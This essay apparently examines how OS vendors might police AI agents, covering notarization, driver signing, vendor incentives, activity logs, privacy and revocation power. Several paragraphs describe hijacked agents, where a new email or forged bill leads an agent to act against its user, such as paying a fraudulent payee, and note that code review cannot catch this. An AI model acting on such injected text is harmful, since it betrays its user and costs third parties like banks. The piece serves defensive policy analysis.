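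In 2018, Apple introduced notarization on the Mac, combining a developer's signature with an automated scan. Snell recounts that scammers responded by talking people through the steps for opening apps that had not passed. When Apple made those steps tedious enough, most scammers moved on, generally to persuading people to paste commands into Terminal. Apple made the crime harder each time, but the new method is uncomfortably close to prompt injection, because the attacker supplies only text and a trusted program acts on it.

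Signed code can also be dangerous without being malicious. Microsoft's baseline requires Windows to accept only signed and certified drivers, the programs that operate hardware. It also requires separate protection against drivers with known flaws, which would be unnecessary if every certified driver were safe.

Vendors would probably do well against fake agents, such as a banking trojan that calls itself an assistant, because these are ordinary malware. Hijacked agents are much harder to catch. Reviewers look for harmful code, and a hijacked agent may have none. Apple treats an app that changes its behaviour after review as a fraud, but an agent's behaviour is supposed to change with every request, and a new email can be enough to make it act against its user.

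### What the vendors stand to gain

Microsoft, Apple and Google all make their own assistants and benefit if people use agents more. They bear little of the cost when an agent harms someone else, such as a bank that has to refund a stolen payment.

Microsoft also charges for oversight. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month by itself, or $180,000 a year for a company where 1,000 people use agents. This revenue gives Microsoft a reason to keep improving the product, and I suspect it is the main reason its controls for companies are so far ahead of those for home users. But Microsoft also earns more as agents spread, so it is unlikely to be the first to conclude that a company should use fewer of them.

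But vendors lose customers if people stop trusting their devices. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that third parties don't have the same incentives to protect users as Google and the phone makers do. A Microsoft security executive told Help Net Security that the company itself uses hundreds of thousands of agents, which gives it a further reason to want its controls to work.

The argument from trust is convincing for harm that users notice and blame on their phone. It is much weaker for harm to outsiders, who aren't the vendor's customers in that transaction. It also doesn't show that a vendor would treat its own assistant as strictly as a rival's, which was the European Commission's concern about Google. A record of every suspension, with the reason and how long it took, would help settle this. It would show, for example, if Google suspended rivals within hours but left Gemini running for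 weeks with a comparable flaw.

### A log of the agent is a log of its user

A user investigating a missing electricity payment needs to know the payee, the amount and which email the account number came from. A year of such records would also reveal the user's debts, doctors and friends. The more tasks a person hands over to an agent, the more private information its log contains.

Android's activity log avoids this by leaving out the details of each call. Microsoft's principles allow agents on Windows to collect data only for "clearly defined purposes". That is a reasonable start, but a clearly defined purpose such as "security" can still justify keeping almost any data.

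At work, giving an agent an identity separate from the employee's might help protect the employee's privacy, because security staff who suspect the agent can examine its activity without reading everything the employee has done. They would still learn a good deal about the employee, since the agent was following the employee's requests.

One compromise would be to keep the detailed log on the device and send the vendor only a fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The vendor couldn't read the log from the code, but the user could later prove to the bank that the agent hadn't rewritten it. This would help with disputes over single payments, but the vendor couldn't notice that the same forged bill was hijacking agents in ten thousand homes unless some information about the agents' actions left those homes.

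If a vendor can stop an agent everywhere, others will want to use that power. A government might ask the vendor to block an agent that helps people get around censorship, or to hand over an agent's logs because that is easier than searching the user's phone. Chan and colleagues discuss loss of privacy and concentration of power as drawbacks of making agents more visible. Vendors could reduce the risk from concentrated power by publishing every revocation, along with who requested it and why, and by letting the agent's developer appeal to someone outside the company.

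Researchers can investigate part of the privacy question without a vendor's help by recording what a test phone sends while an agent pays a bill. If the traffic is encrypted, they may learn only how much data the phone sent and where. Finding out what data the vendor keeps and who can read it would take an independent auditor with access to the vendor's servers.
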